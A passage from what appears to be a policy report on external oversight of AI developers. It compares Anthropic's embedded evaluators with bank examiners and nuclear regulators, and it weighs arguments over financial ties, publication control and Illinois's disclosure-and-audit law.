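Financial ties are another difference. Anthropic directly pays its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

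People who want stronger oversight of AI have often looked to other industries for a model. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that very powerful AI might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. That agency checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons, whereas the NRC licenses individual plants. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is closer to the subject of this report. It suggests that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly, building on established auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. An indicator would be one such claim, with the advantage of being reported every quarter in the same form.

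Anthropic prefers a comparison with banks, where regulators place examiners inside the largest institutions. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of established process, while six people at an AI lab would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The volume of documents is a good argument for indicators, because six people who can't read everything could still check a few well-defined numbers thoroughly.

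There are also arguments against formal oversight, or at least against having it soon. Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies worry that outsiders' reports will leak trade secrets, and Reuters had reported before the October announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR makes a more practical case for trying out methods "without the additional friction" of a formal relationship, though it warns readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight that the public can rely on. Its case seems right for definitions that may change within months, but it is less convincing for accuracy, because a company can end an informal arrangement when the findings become uncomfortable.

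Illinois requires AI companies to disclose how they manage risk and, from 2028, to have an auditor check that they do what they disclosed. Akerman, a law firm, compares the law to securities regulation because the state does not decide which models are acceptable. The NRC's indicator program is voluntary, so a state could borrow most of its reporting system without licensing AI models. But the state could not borrow the reason nuclear licensees cooperate, which is that plants with good numbers have usually had fewer inspections.
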